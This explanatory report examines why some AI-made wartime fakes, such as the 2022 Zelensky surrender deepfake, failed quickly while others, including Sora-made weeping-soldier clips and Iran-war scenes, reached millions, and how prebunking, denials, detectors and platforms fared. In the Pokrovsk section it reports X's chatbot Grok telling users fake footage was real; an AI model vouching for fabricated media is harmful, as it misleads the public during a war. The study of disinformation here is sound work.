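# Why some wartime synthetic media fail quickly and others spread

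## What is wartime synthetic media, and what does it mean for a fake to fail?

Wartime synthetic media is video, audio or still images made or altered with AI and circulated during an armed conflict. Governments, supporters of either side and people who just want to earn money from views all post it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the war in Gaza and the fighting between India and Pakistan each brought a wave of it, and a larger wave followed the American and Israeli attacks on Iran at the end of February 2026. Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, counted more than 500 debunks (corrections of falsehoods already circulating) by the news agency AFP in about the first month of that war, a rate the agency had never seen in a crisis. Between a fifth and a quarter of them concerned AI.

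Some of these fakes collapse within hours, while others collect millions of views before anyone with authority objects. Five defences might explain part of the difference:

- prebunking, which means warning people about a falsehood or a technique before they meet it
- fast denials through official channels
- detectors, meaning software that estimates from the file itself whether AI made it
- provenance standards, which attach to a file a verifiable record of where it came from and how people edited it
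- action by the platforms, such as labels and takedowns (the removal of a post or an account)

Fakes also differ in quality, timing and audience, so a defence can easily get credit that belongs to a clumsy forger.

### Four kinds of fake

A deepfake shows a real, identifiable person saying or doing something they never said or did. The best-known wartime case is a March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to surrender.

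A voice clone is AI-made speech that imitates a real person's voice. In March 2024 a news presenter posted on X what he said was a recording of Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, talking to a deputy about an attack on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated (Mohamed, 2026, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*).

A synthetic scene is AI-made footage of an event, with no known person in it. A clip from November 2026 appeared to show a skyscraper damaged in a Houthi attack on Riyadh. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) rejected the clip because established outlets covering the attack had not carried it and two online tools flagged it as either edited or AI-generated.

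Recycled footage, the comparison case, is real footage from another time or place that someone presents as new. It needs no AI. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) gives several examples, including footage of a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, that X users passed off as a scene from the Iran war in March 2026. A perfect AI detector would pass that clip as genuine because it shows a real explosion.

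Recycled media and false captions still make up most of the visual misinformation that people catch. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted more than 150,000 pairs of X posts and Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write and other users rate. Real media with a misleading caption accounted for 60% of the image cases and 76% of the video cases, while AI-generated material accounted for 16% and 13%. Those figures cover all subjects and stop in January 2026, before the Iran war. Fact-checkers' counts from that war show a higher AI share, but they differ from each other. At the Indian outlet The Quint, nearly half of the claims its fact-checkers examined in the first 26 days carried AI-made visuals, at least twice AFP's share. Each team chooses what to check, so neither figure measures the share of AI-made visuals in circulation.

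The word "deepfake" is used loosely. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Propaganda* that journalists and researchers apply it to anything from non-consensual images of people to all content made with generative AI. Ordinary users stretch it further. Researchers at University College Cork, writing in The Conversation, described Twitter users early in the Ukraine war who applied it to videos with false subtitles. The narrow meaning, a fake of a real person, is worth keeping because that person can appear in public and deny it, whereas a fake of a burning skyscraper can be refuted only by someone who can get a camera to the site.

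### From first post to repost

A fake starts with seeding, the first upload. Amplification follows, as users share the post and recommendation systems show it to people who follow neither the account nor the subject. News media or officials may then pick it up, and it may be rebutted, labeled or removed. Finally, copies may be reposted elsewhere or months later. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *The Life Cycle Method* divides a whole campaign in a similar way, but adds a planning stage at the start and a final stage in which the manipulators adapt to the defenders' response.

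The speed of the early stages is the main difficulty. During the Iran war, an account on X posted an AI-made video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower collapsing. According to Chopra, an analyst remarked twenty hours later that it had 10 million views and no Community Note. A note appeared a few hours after that, when the video had passed 12 million views. This was slow, but not extremely slow. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median time before anyone wrote a first note on an AI-generated video on X was 11.3 hours, and a note stays hidden until enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

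Pickup changes the kind of audience as well as its size. The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted AI-generated satellite images of an American radar in Qatar supposedly destroyed by an Iranian drone. According to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), the post drew almost a million views under the newspaper's name. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) ranks influence operations in six categories, which rise as a message moves from one community to several, then to mainstream media, to celebrities or politicians, and at the top to a policy response or a call for violence. According to Nimmo, stories that spread on several platforms usually either stall or reach the press, so a good time to expose them is just before pickup.

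A fake can resurface after it has been debunked. In September 2026 the British fact-checkers at Full Fact again had to debunk a fake video of a weeping Ukrainian soldier, which had reappeared in a compilation on Facebook (Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026)). A fake can also lose its disclosure as it is copied. In Sudan, members of the public made a fake recording of the paramilitary commander known as Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. Mohamed reports that it was disclosed as AI-generated when it first circulated, but others later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it.

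The five defences enter this sequence at different points.

| Defence | When it acts | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | Before a viewer meets the fake | Prepares people to doubt a particular claim or a familiar technique |
| Provenance standards | At creation, and again at viewing | A camera or generator signs the file; a platform or reader checks the record |
| Detectors | At upload, or when a journalist or official examines the file | Estimate whether AI made it, as grounds for a label or a rebuttal |
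| Official channels | Once the fake has surfaced | Supply a denial, or fresh footage of the person or place |
| Platform action | From upload through to reposting | Demotes, labels or removes posts, cuts off payments, blocks known copies |

Prebunking and provenance have to be in place before anyone knows which fake is coming, while a denial can only come after the fake appears. In practice the stages overlap, since a fake can be under rebuttal on one platform while it is still gaining viewers on another. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) maps defences onto the stages of a disinformation attack and makes the same reservation about its own scheme. It uses the scheme because it shows where defenders can intervene, and says they need to interrupt only one stage. For a fake with many copies, interrupting one stage is enough only if the interruption reaches the copies too.

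### Reach, belief, attitude and action

A fake can have four effects. Reach is how many times people viewed it. Belief is how many of those viewers thought it was real. A lasting change in attitude means that viewers think differently of a person, an army or a cause well after the viewing. Action is what somebody does as a result, such as selling shares, fleeing a town or laying down arms. Most published figures measure reach because platforms display it. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* compares the frameworks that researchers use. It separates "potential impact", which analysts infer from digital traces such as views and shares, from "effective impact", which usually takes research on human subjects to establish. Most of the frameworks do not clearly separate the two.

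A view count is a rough measure even of reach. X counts two views when one person opens a post on a laptop and then on a phone, and it also counts authors' views of their own posts (*About view counts*). Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a clip on its short-video service starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. The Burj Khalifa video's 12 million views therefore came from fewer than 12 million people, including some who watched to laugh at it or debunk it.

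Other errors make view counts understate the audience. X does not count views of a post embedded in a news article, and the public total excludes copies shared in private WhatsApp chats. Nimmo describes the same problem with the estimate that 126 million American Facebook users may have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency between 2015 and 2017. The figure left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and it did not show how often each person saw the material or whether it reached people who were not on social media. Because view counts can overstate or understate the audience, no standard discount will convert views into people.

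Belief is harder to observe, and the available substitutes are imperfect. Mohamed coded 106 of the most-liked comments under the cloned recording of al-Burhan and found that about 82% expressed distrust and 9% expressed trust. The distrust is not clear evidence that the fake failed, because it covered the presenter's caption as well as the audio. Of the reasons that distrustful commenters gave, 37% concerned the source and only 10% concerned AI. In another 16%, the commenter accepted the recording as real but disputed the caption. Commenters are also a small and unusually motivated part of any audience. In a larger study, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) found that misleading X posts with AI-generated content drew about 12% more views than other misleading posts, after adjusting for topic, account size and similar factors.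 Yet 77% of the AI posts were rated in the lowest class of believability, compared with 62% of the others. A language model assigned these ratings, and the team checked a sample against human coders. The ratings describe how plausible a post looks, not what its viewers concluded.

A fake can change people's attitudes even when they don't believe it. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) cites several such results, including Hameleers and Marquart's 2023 finding that even deepfakes lacking credibility can damage perceptions of a politician. Finding out whether the damage lasts requires questioning the same people again weeks later. Some propagandists rely on the effect. An Indian political consultant told Daepp and colleagues that his team made an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish so that everyone would know AI had produced it, and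 that viewers who shared the message did not care. During the Iran war, after a strike killed children at a school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted a photograph of a bloodied backpack that AFP judged very likely AI-generated. One Reddit user showed the same indifference, writing, "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real."

Action is the rarest effect and the one whose timing is easiest to establish. In 2023 a fake image of a bombed Pentagon set off a stock market sell-off, even though people believed it only very briefly. The market quickly recovered. Reach may matter little for this measure, since a cloned voice giving a false order may need to reach only one commander. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that Nimmo's scale works well for operations that seek virality but poorly for those that do not need wide exposure. Calling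 a fake a failure is therefore incomplete without saying which of the four effects it failed to have.

None of the four measures captures the harm from the liar's dividend, which is the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-made. Even a fake that fools nobody can add to the dividend, because it requires only that the public knows convincing fakes exist.

### Why incidents are hard to compare

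Defences against wartime fakes seldom operate alone, and when several act on the same post, its failure or spread cannot show which of them mattered. The Zelensky video faced an advance warning, a personal denial and platform removals. During the Iran war, Community Notes and professional fact-checks operated alongside a new rule under which X suspended creators from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they posted AI war videos without a label.

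The record of incidents is also lopsided because researchers can study only the fakes that somebody noticed. It omits fakes so good that no one challenged them and dull ones that few people saw. The Media Manipulation Casebook's selection criteria include how much media coverage and institutional response a case drew, which is sensible for a teaching collection but favors fakes that attracted attention. The large X datasets have gaps too. Drolsbach and colleagues could include only posts whose notes other users had rated helpful, and only about one in nine proposed notes reaches that status, according to a figure cited by Chrysidis and colleagues. Chrysidis and colleagues had to drop posts that were no longer accessible, including those from suspended accounts. Their data would therefore miss a takedown that worked within minutes, and may understate how well platform action works. Investigators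 also usually arrive late, as Nimmo notes, and have to reconstruct the first hours from partial records.

Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the defence. The note on the Burj Khalifa video, for example, can have affected only the views that came after the first 12 million. If views slowed from then on, the note may have been the cause, or the post may have run out of audience, as posts do after a day. An experiment can provide the comparison by showing the same fake to two randomly chosen groups, only one of which has had the warning or the label. But experiments are less realistic, because the participants know they are in a study, the researchers pick the fake, and usually nobody taking part is under fire.

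## Why did the Zelensky surrender video fail within hours?

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a video about a minute long appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. By the end of the day, he had denied it on camera, Ukrainians were mocking it, and Meta, YouTube and Twitter were taking it down. The video failed in that few Ukrainians seem to have believed it and there is no good evidence that any soldier obeyed it, though it is much less certain how many people watched it.

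### From the warning to the removals

The Ukrainian government expected a fake like this. On 2 March its Center for Strategic Communication warned that the country's enemies might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky announcing a surrender, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). CyberScoop's *Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers ahead* (2022) reports that soldiers were warning each other about the same thing on Telegram that day. Ukraine's military intelligence agency also released a video that month on how state-sponsored deepfakes could spread panic.

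Two weeks after the warning, hackers took over the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran messages in Zelensky's name. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported the same day, in its *Russian War Report* (2022), that the messages urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and claimed that he had tried to take Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv. The hackers also got into a news website. Accounts differ on whether it was the channel's own site or one called Today, and on whether the hackers posted the whole clip there or only a still.

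A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel called Operational posted the video the same day. The file's metadata gave a creation time only two hours before that upload. This may mean the channel was close to whoever made the fake, but a creation time can also record when somebody saved a copy. The clip also appeared on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte, a Russian social network.

Ukraine 24 announced on Facebook that the message was fake, and according to Wired, Zelensky posted a video of his own within minutes. He called the fake a childish provocation. According to *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022), he added that the Russian soldiers were the ones who should lay down their arms and go home. He also addressed the US Congress by video that day, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that he had given up.

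Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta's head of security policy, said the company had removed the clip under its policy on misleading manipulated media and had alerted other platforms. YouTube also removed uploads. Twitter removed copies that users posted to deceive people but left up those that exposed the fake, according to NPR's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). The companies' quoted statements gave no times, so outsiders can't tell how long the clip stayed up on each platform. Taran (2026) wrote in *States and disinformation* that the video had hundreds of thousands of views before Facebook removed it, but the March 2022 accounts from Wired, NPR and DFRLab gave no view count to confirm that figure.

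The video lasted longer on Russian networks. Accounts on VKontakte amplified both the ticker messages and the clip. Some Russian commenters did not accept the denial and guessed that Zelensky had uploaded the video himself in desperation and then backtracked. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) found that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels began to call the video a fake themselves, while bragging that it had still made some Ukrainian troops surrender. DFRLab cites no evidence for that claim, but the channels evidently thought the video was still worth discussing after everybody had recognised it as fake.

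### Five explanations

Experts disagreed almost at once about what the video's failure meant. Shane Huntley, who ran Google's Threat Analysis Group, suggested that people might be well aware of how easy videos are to fake and how quickly platforms remove fakes. Others thought the case was too favorable to the defenders to support that conclusion. Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that helps people use video to protect human rights, called it the best-case scenario for detecting a deepfake. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, pointed out that even crude fakes can stay online for hours or days, long enough to matter in a fast-moving war.

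The fake was crude. The head did not fit the body, the body barely moved, and the voice and accent were wrong, although NPR thought the lip-sync passable. Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC ranked it among the worst he had seen. Viewers who rejected the video pointed to these flaws, so crudeness has the most direct evidence of the five explanations. But a crude fake does not always fail. Gregory's counter-example was a 2021 video from Myanmar in which a former minister, then in military detention, appeared to say he had given cash and gold to the ousted leader Aung San Suu Kyi. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people suspected a deepfake. Technical analysis never settled whether it was one, partly because the video quality was so poor, and the minister was not free to say.

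A better-made deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing a surrender appeared a few days later. It is not a useful test of how much quality mattered because the man who shared it soon admitted that it was fake and told the Russians to learn from it, according to Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender*.

The advance warning matched the fake unusually well, since it named both the president and the message. Roman Osadchuk, the DFRLab researcher who covered the incident, thought it had helped Ukrainians recognise the video, but nobody measured how many viewers had heard the warning or whether those who had were quicker to reject the clip. The warning may also have helped even if no viewer remembered it, because a government that expects a particular fake can prepare its answer. Wired partly credits Ukraine's preparation for the quick response.

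Zelensky, the one person who could settle the question, quickly denied the surrender in a video of his own, which anyone could compare with the fake. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* points out that he had already recorded several videos against the same background for his official pages, where the fake never appeared. It is less clear how many people the denial persuaded. Viewers quickly spotted the flaws, and if the mockery came first, Zelensky was confirming what most Ukrainians already thought. Reports from that day do not give the order, but they do show that the denial depended on trust, because some Russians who saw the same clip took it for a change of heart.

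The platforms' removal of the video can explain why fewer people saw it, but not why those who did see it laughed. The removal also came late and depended on other people's work. Meta acted after someone alerted it, Twitter credited outside investigative reporting, and Christopher Paul of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, was sure that people, not software, had spotted the clip at Facebook. The video kept circulating on VKontakte, but comparing that network with Facebook doesn't isolate the effect of removal, because their users differed in many other ways, and many on VKontakte had reason to want the video to be true.

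Finally, a surrender made little sense to Ukrainians in mid-March 2022. Ukraine 24 told viewers in its statement that no one was going to give up, least of all while the Russian army was taking losses. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, said that a more professional video could have caused a lot of confusion if it had come out early in a more successful advance on Kyiv. Because he changed both the quality and the timing, we can't tell from his remark which mattered more. The Russian commenters, who found a desperate Zelensky easier to imagine, provide some indirect evidence that expectations mattered.

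### Why one case cannot separate them

All five conditions held at once. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and this incident shows the outcome of only one. The video might have failed because of its poor quality alone. It might equally have caused a few hours of confusion if Zelensky had been asleep or out of contact.

The conditions also affected each other, which makes them difficult even to rank. The warning prepared the government to reply, and the forgery was so crude that the platforms could easily decide to remove it. Zelensky's fame brought the warning international coverage, spread his reply, and may have made the platforms act faster.

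Other incidents in which some of these conditions were missing help a little to explain the failure. In one, hackers used doctored footage of a former president, Petro Poroshenko, on a Zoom call with members of Ukraine's International Legion. They blamed the visual glitches on a poor connection and got the legion members to agree with inflammatory comments about Zelensky. The imitation worked even though it was flawed and Poroshenko is famous. Fame therefore protects a target mainly when the fake is public, since on a private call there was no crowd to mock the image and the real Poroshenko could not step in.

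### Less famous targets

DFRLab's review of the war up to April 2024 concluded that AI-manipulated videos had yet to fool a broad audience. Propagandists still kept making fake videos of officials. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media-monitoring organisation, analysed a deepfake in which the official Rostyslav Shurma appeared to favour capitulation. His expressions did not match his voice, and his Ukrainian repeatedly included Russian phrases.

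In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that the clips collected about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The article does not name the lawmakers or report whether they replied, whether Telegram removed anything, or how many viewers were deceived.

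A lawmaker can also film a denial, but fewer people know a lawmaker's voice well enough to notice a bad imitation, and foreign newsrooms have less reason to carry the reply. The message had probably also become easier to believe. *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026) describes a summer in which Zelensky fired his popular defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Street protests followed, and weeks later Fedorov called for wartime elections. In that climate, a politician who wanted talks would have seemed less absurd than a president who surrendered in March 2022.

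Even with those advantages, 130,000 views is a modest total. Fakes of people who do not exist have done far better.

### Soldiers nobody knows

In November 2025, while Russian troops were fighting for the eastern city of Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-made clips showed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping. Their message was much the same as that of the 2022 Zelensky video, that Ukraine was giving up, but no leader delivered it. Most of the clips showed anonymous men in uniform.

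Many of the fakes were poorly made. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, examined three clips from a 5 November X post claiming that thousands of soldiers were surrendering. All three carried the visible logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. One man in the background had no face. The soldiers begged the Russian people for forgiveness in strange high-pitched voices. Most of them wore no national symbols, and one of the few flags on a uniform was upside down.

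The clips spread widely regardless. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* reports that on 6 November the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita found such videos on X in at least 13 languages, with millions of views. Few of the posts had a visible Community Note, and X's chatbot, Grok, told users that the footage was real. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by AFP's German-language fact-checkers, examined more than 70 accounts that shared AI-made images and videos of this kind in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Newspapers or magazines in Russian and Serbian also published the material. TikTok told AFP that it had deleted accounts that appeared to be behind the videos, but some already had several million views. At the end of August 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) was still debunking a clip of a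 sobbing 23-year-old conscript that had been online since 2025.

| | Zelensky, March 2022 | Two lawmakers, August 2026 | Pokrovsk soldiers, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could deny it in person | The president | The lawmakers | Nobody, in most clips |
| Specific warning beforehand | Yes, two weeks earlier | None reported | None reported |
| Visible flaws | Obvious | Not reported | Common, often with the Sora logo |
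| Main channels | Hacked news outlets, Facebook, YouTube, Telegram, VKontakte | Telegram | TikTok, YouTube, X and others |
| Platform action | Removals the same day | None reported | Accounts deleted after millions of views |
| Reported views | No reliable count | About 130,000 in two weeks | Millions |

So crudeness alone does not keep a fake from reaching a large audience, though it may still keep that audience from believing it. A quick denial is not enough either. Ukraine had rejected the claim of a mass surrender by 5 November, the date of the post that Malashenko examined. Zelensky could refute the video of himself just by appearing on camera, but no official could produce the weeping conscript, because he did not exist. A government also has an interest in insisting that its army is holding out, and a viewer in Warsaw or Athens cannot easily check whether it is.

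Surrender was also more believable of soldiers than of the president. Soldiers in a besieged city sometimes do surrender, so the fakers only had to exaggerate. Myth Detector's *Reports and footage claiming that Ukrainian soldiers were captured in Pokrovsk* found posts that put the number who had surrendered at 47,000 or 50,000 and mixed AI clips with old photographs, most of which showed captured Russians or foreigners fighting for Russia.

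A few of the clips did use real people's faces. One weeping soldier looked like Alexei Gubanov, a Russian YouTuber in exile, who posted a video saying it was not him and complaining that many people believed it was. He could deny being the soldier, but he was in no position to say what was happening at Pokrovsk. AFP's analysis suggests that propagandists now prefer AI-generated faces, stock-photo models or masked figures, partly because a real person may sue or get the video deleted quickly.

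Anonymity was one of several changes that could help explain the millions of views. Video generators had improved a great deal since 2022. TikTok shows short clips to people who never asked for them, while a Telegram channel mostly reaches its subscribers. There were also dozens of clips, so removing one left the rest in place. It is not clear whether a single campaign was behind them. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation saw signs of a coordinated network, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading*. But Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AFP that the activity did not necessarily look coordinated, and a NewsGuard analyst thought some of the uploaders might just want TikTok income.

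The Pokrovsk clips might have spread because of their audience rather than the anonymity of the people in them. Most had foreign-language captions, and foreigners know less than Ukrainians do about how a Ukrainian soldier talks or where he wears his flag. But videos that target Ukrainians have since drawn large audiences with invented people too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026) describes three from the spring of 2026. In one, viewed more than 915,000 times on Facebook, a soldier who has not been home for two years asks what his sacrifice is for if politicians are building houses on the French Riviera. A fabricated rabbi drew 557,000 views on TikTok, and another soldier, who accused Zelensky of fighting on until no one was left, drew 425,000. If these counts are even roughly right, the clips reached far more people than the lawmakers did, though some views may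 be artificial because networks of empty accounts often inflate a video's numbers in its first hours.

None of the three videos needed viewers to accept a particular event. A soldier's bitterness about corrupt politicians is an opinion, so fact-checkers have no time or place to check. Flag-raising videos take the opposite approach and claim a specific event in a real place. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, counted at least 35 videos from June to August 2026 that it suspected of AI alteration. In these, Russian sources insert unnamed soldiers with flags into footage of identifiable locations to claim villages that Russian troops have not entered. Analysts usually check battlefield footage by matching the landscape to a map, and these videos pass that check because the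 landscape is real.

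## Which wartime fakes reached millions, and what did they have in common?

Some fakes drew far more views than the Pokrovsk clips. They came from the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran a month later, and the Iran war that began on 28 February 2026. Most show missiles, explosions or ruins, with no identifiable person. One of the most influential, however, attributed a false admission to a general who spoke to the press twice on the day the fake appeared.

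### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India launched missile strikes on Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day a video circulated in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, seemed to regret the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Somebody had added an AI-generated voice to footage of a press conference he gave on 27 December 2024. The Indian fact-checkers at Alt News recognised the original because the same journalists sat in the same order, wearing the same clothes. Their detector rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated and the visuals only 3%, so checking the visuals alone would probably have missed the fake. Chatterjee reported on 9 May, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, that Hany Farid, who had also commented on the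 Zelensky fake, found that the mouth movements did not match the words.

By then several newsrooms had treated the admission as real. News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip, and the *Times of India*, *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* reported that Pakistan had admitted the losses. Alt News found that the *Times of India* later rewrote its headline and text, while the other three took their versions down.

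The video's two most viewed posts on X had 824,800 and 365,000 views by 14 May, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). Neither post got a Community Note. Their combined total of about 1.2 million views is modest beside the other fakes in this section, but it excludes television, the newspapers' websites and WhatsApp, where the video was also circulating. Nobody has published a count for those.

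The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* reports that Chaudhry actually told reporters that day that Pakistan had shot down 25 Israeli-made drones and that Indian reports of Pakistani missile strikes on 15 places were false. But Indians had fewer ways than usual to hear him. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* says India had already blocked about a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including that of the newspaper *Dawn*, and during the fighting it ordered X to block access in India to some 8,000 accounts. Many Indians would not have believed the Pakistani army's spokesman anyway.

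A deepfake from the same weeks, in which Donald Trump threatened to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India, got a different response. The post that ISD tracked received a Community Note in less than a day, and every identical copy carried a "manipulated media" tag. ISD suggests that deepfakes of less famous people are harder for volunteers and detection tools to identify with confidence. The Trump post still collected 793,300 views, almost as many as the leading Chaudhry post. ISD does not report how many of those views came before the note, so the comparison cannot show whether the label helped.

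The largest AI fake of the India-Pakistan conflict was a picture that appeared to show the Rawalpindi cricket stadium in ruins after an Indian strike. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) found that one X user's post of the image had 9.6 million views and 12,700 reposts, and that a similar fake from another account had a million views. Neither post had a Community Note when the paper was written. Of the 437 misleading X posts in the paper's sample, only 73 had one.

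Many of the successful fakes did not use AI. Pakistan's government posted a montage that included a clip from the video game Arma III. The post drew 2.4 million views and went more than 20 hours without a note. An X user presented footage of a January 2025 plane crash in Philadelphia as the destruction of Karachi's port. That post drew 2.9 million views, even though a note appeared within 40 minutes.

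### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and Iran fired missiles back. About a week later, BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* put the combined views of the three most popular fake videos at more than 100 million. An AI-generated image of dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 27 million views. A TikTok video that claimed to show an Israeli F-35 being shot down had 21.1 million, but the footage came from a flight simulator. TikTok removed the video after the BBC got in touch.

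Iranian state outlets helped spread this material but did not necessarily make it. The *Tehran Times* posted an aerial view of a flattened city under the caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". EDMO's *The First AI War*, an analysis by the Iranian fact-checking organisation Factnameh, traced the footage to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes AI scenes of imaginary destruction. The newspaper left the post up after Factnameh had debunked it and X had attached a Community Note. Officials and state media also repeatedly claimed that Iran had downed several F-35s. State television dropped the claim on 10 July, more than two weeks after the ceasefire, and blamed it on a "Zionist psychological operation".

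Israel's supporters also had fakes, such as an AI video of Iranians chanting "we love Israel" in Tehran. A more difficult case is a clip of Evin Prison in Tehran, which Israel struck on 23 June. The grainy black-and-white footage, apparently from a security camera, appeared within minutes and showed an explosion at the entrance. In CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*, Farid said that an AI tool that turns a still image into video may have produced it. Israel's foreign minister shared the clip. Because Israel had attacked the prison, a viewer who looked up the event would have found good reason to trust the footage.

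The best-documented fake of this war was a video that got more than 700,000 views, though it was not the biggest. On 15 June, a Facebook page posted the video, which showed wrecked, smoking buildings, with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down" and that day's date. The page called itself a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. Meta's internal handling of the post is public because someone who had reported it appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. The Board published its findings in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

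Almost every safeguard picked up the Haifa clip, but none had any effect on it. Several commenters wrote that it was AI-generated. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's automated system ranked the reports too low for human review. Meta's misinformation classifier queued the clip for outside fact-checkers the day it was posted, but they had too many posts to review and never reached it. AFP had already debunked a nearly identical TikTok video. However, Meta copies a fact-checker's rating only to posts that closely match the rated one, and the Oversight Board thought the added text may have prevented a match.

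Meta's labelling rules did not help either. The company could label still images automatically from their metadata, but a video got a label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or staff escalated the case to an internal policy team, and neither happened. The policy team examined the clip only after the Board had chosen the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. Meta did not look into the page until the Board asked about it. It then disabled three administrators' accounts for offences such as misrepresenting their identity and inflating engagement, which removed the page and the video. The Board agreed that the clip did not meet the threshold for removal, since it was unlikely to cause violence, but ruled that Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label. Weeks after the original post, the Board's staff found several other copies on Meta's platforms,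 all unlabelled.

### The Iran war since February 2026

The next war produced many more fakes. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. They showed explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened and protesting soldiers who did not exist. One clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, according to a BBC Verify report republished by MyJoyOnline, and another of the Burj Khalifa in flames had tens of millions of views.

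Cyabra, a company that sells analysis of online manipulation, attributes much of this to a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* reports that the campaign drew more than 145 million views in under two weeks and that 19% of the accounts it analysed were inauthentic. Even by that count, about four-fifths of the accounts may have belonged to real users.

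NewsGuard's figures also leave it unclear who was responsible. Lahiri (2026) reported that in the first week NewsGuard found 18 false claims about the war from Iranian sources. By 13 November it had counted 169 from all sources, with hundreds of millions of views. Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, say that the claims overwhelmingly favored Iran but that only a handful originated with Iranian state media. The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* emphasizes the role of governments more, citing an AI-made video of a burning high-rise in Bahrain that accounts associated with the Iranian government shared. The two sources could both be right if state-linked outlets mostly pass on what other people make, as the *Tehran Times* did with its "Doomsday" video. Tuquero (2026) adds that Iran released its own AI imagery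 through state-affiliated channels and used fake accounts to spread favorable messages.

A few fakes reached the public through professional newsrooms. An Iranian agency called SalamPix supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to larger agencies' databases, including those of ANP in the Netherlands and dpa Picture Alliance in Germany, where newsrooms picked them up. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* that RTL Nieuws, *Der Spiegel* and their own employer, Deutsche Welle, published SalamPix images. The Decoder also names *Die Zeit*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, WDR and *Stern*, and reports that an Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without saying where they came from.

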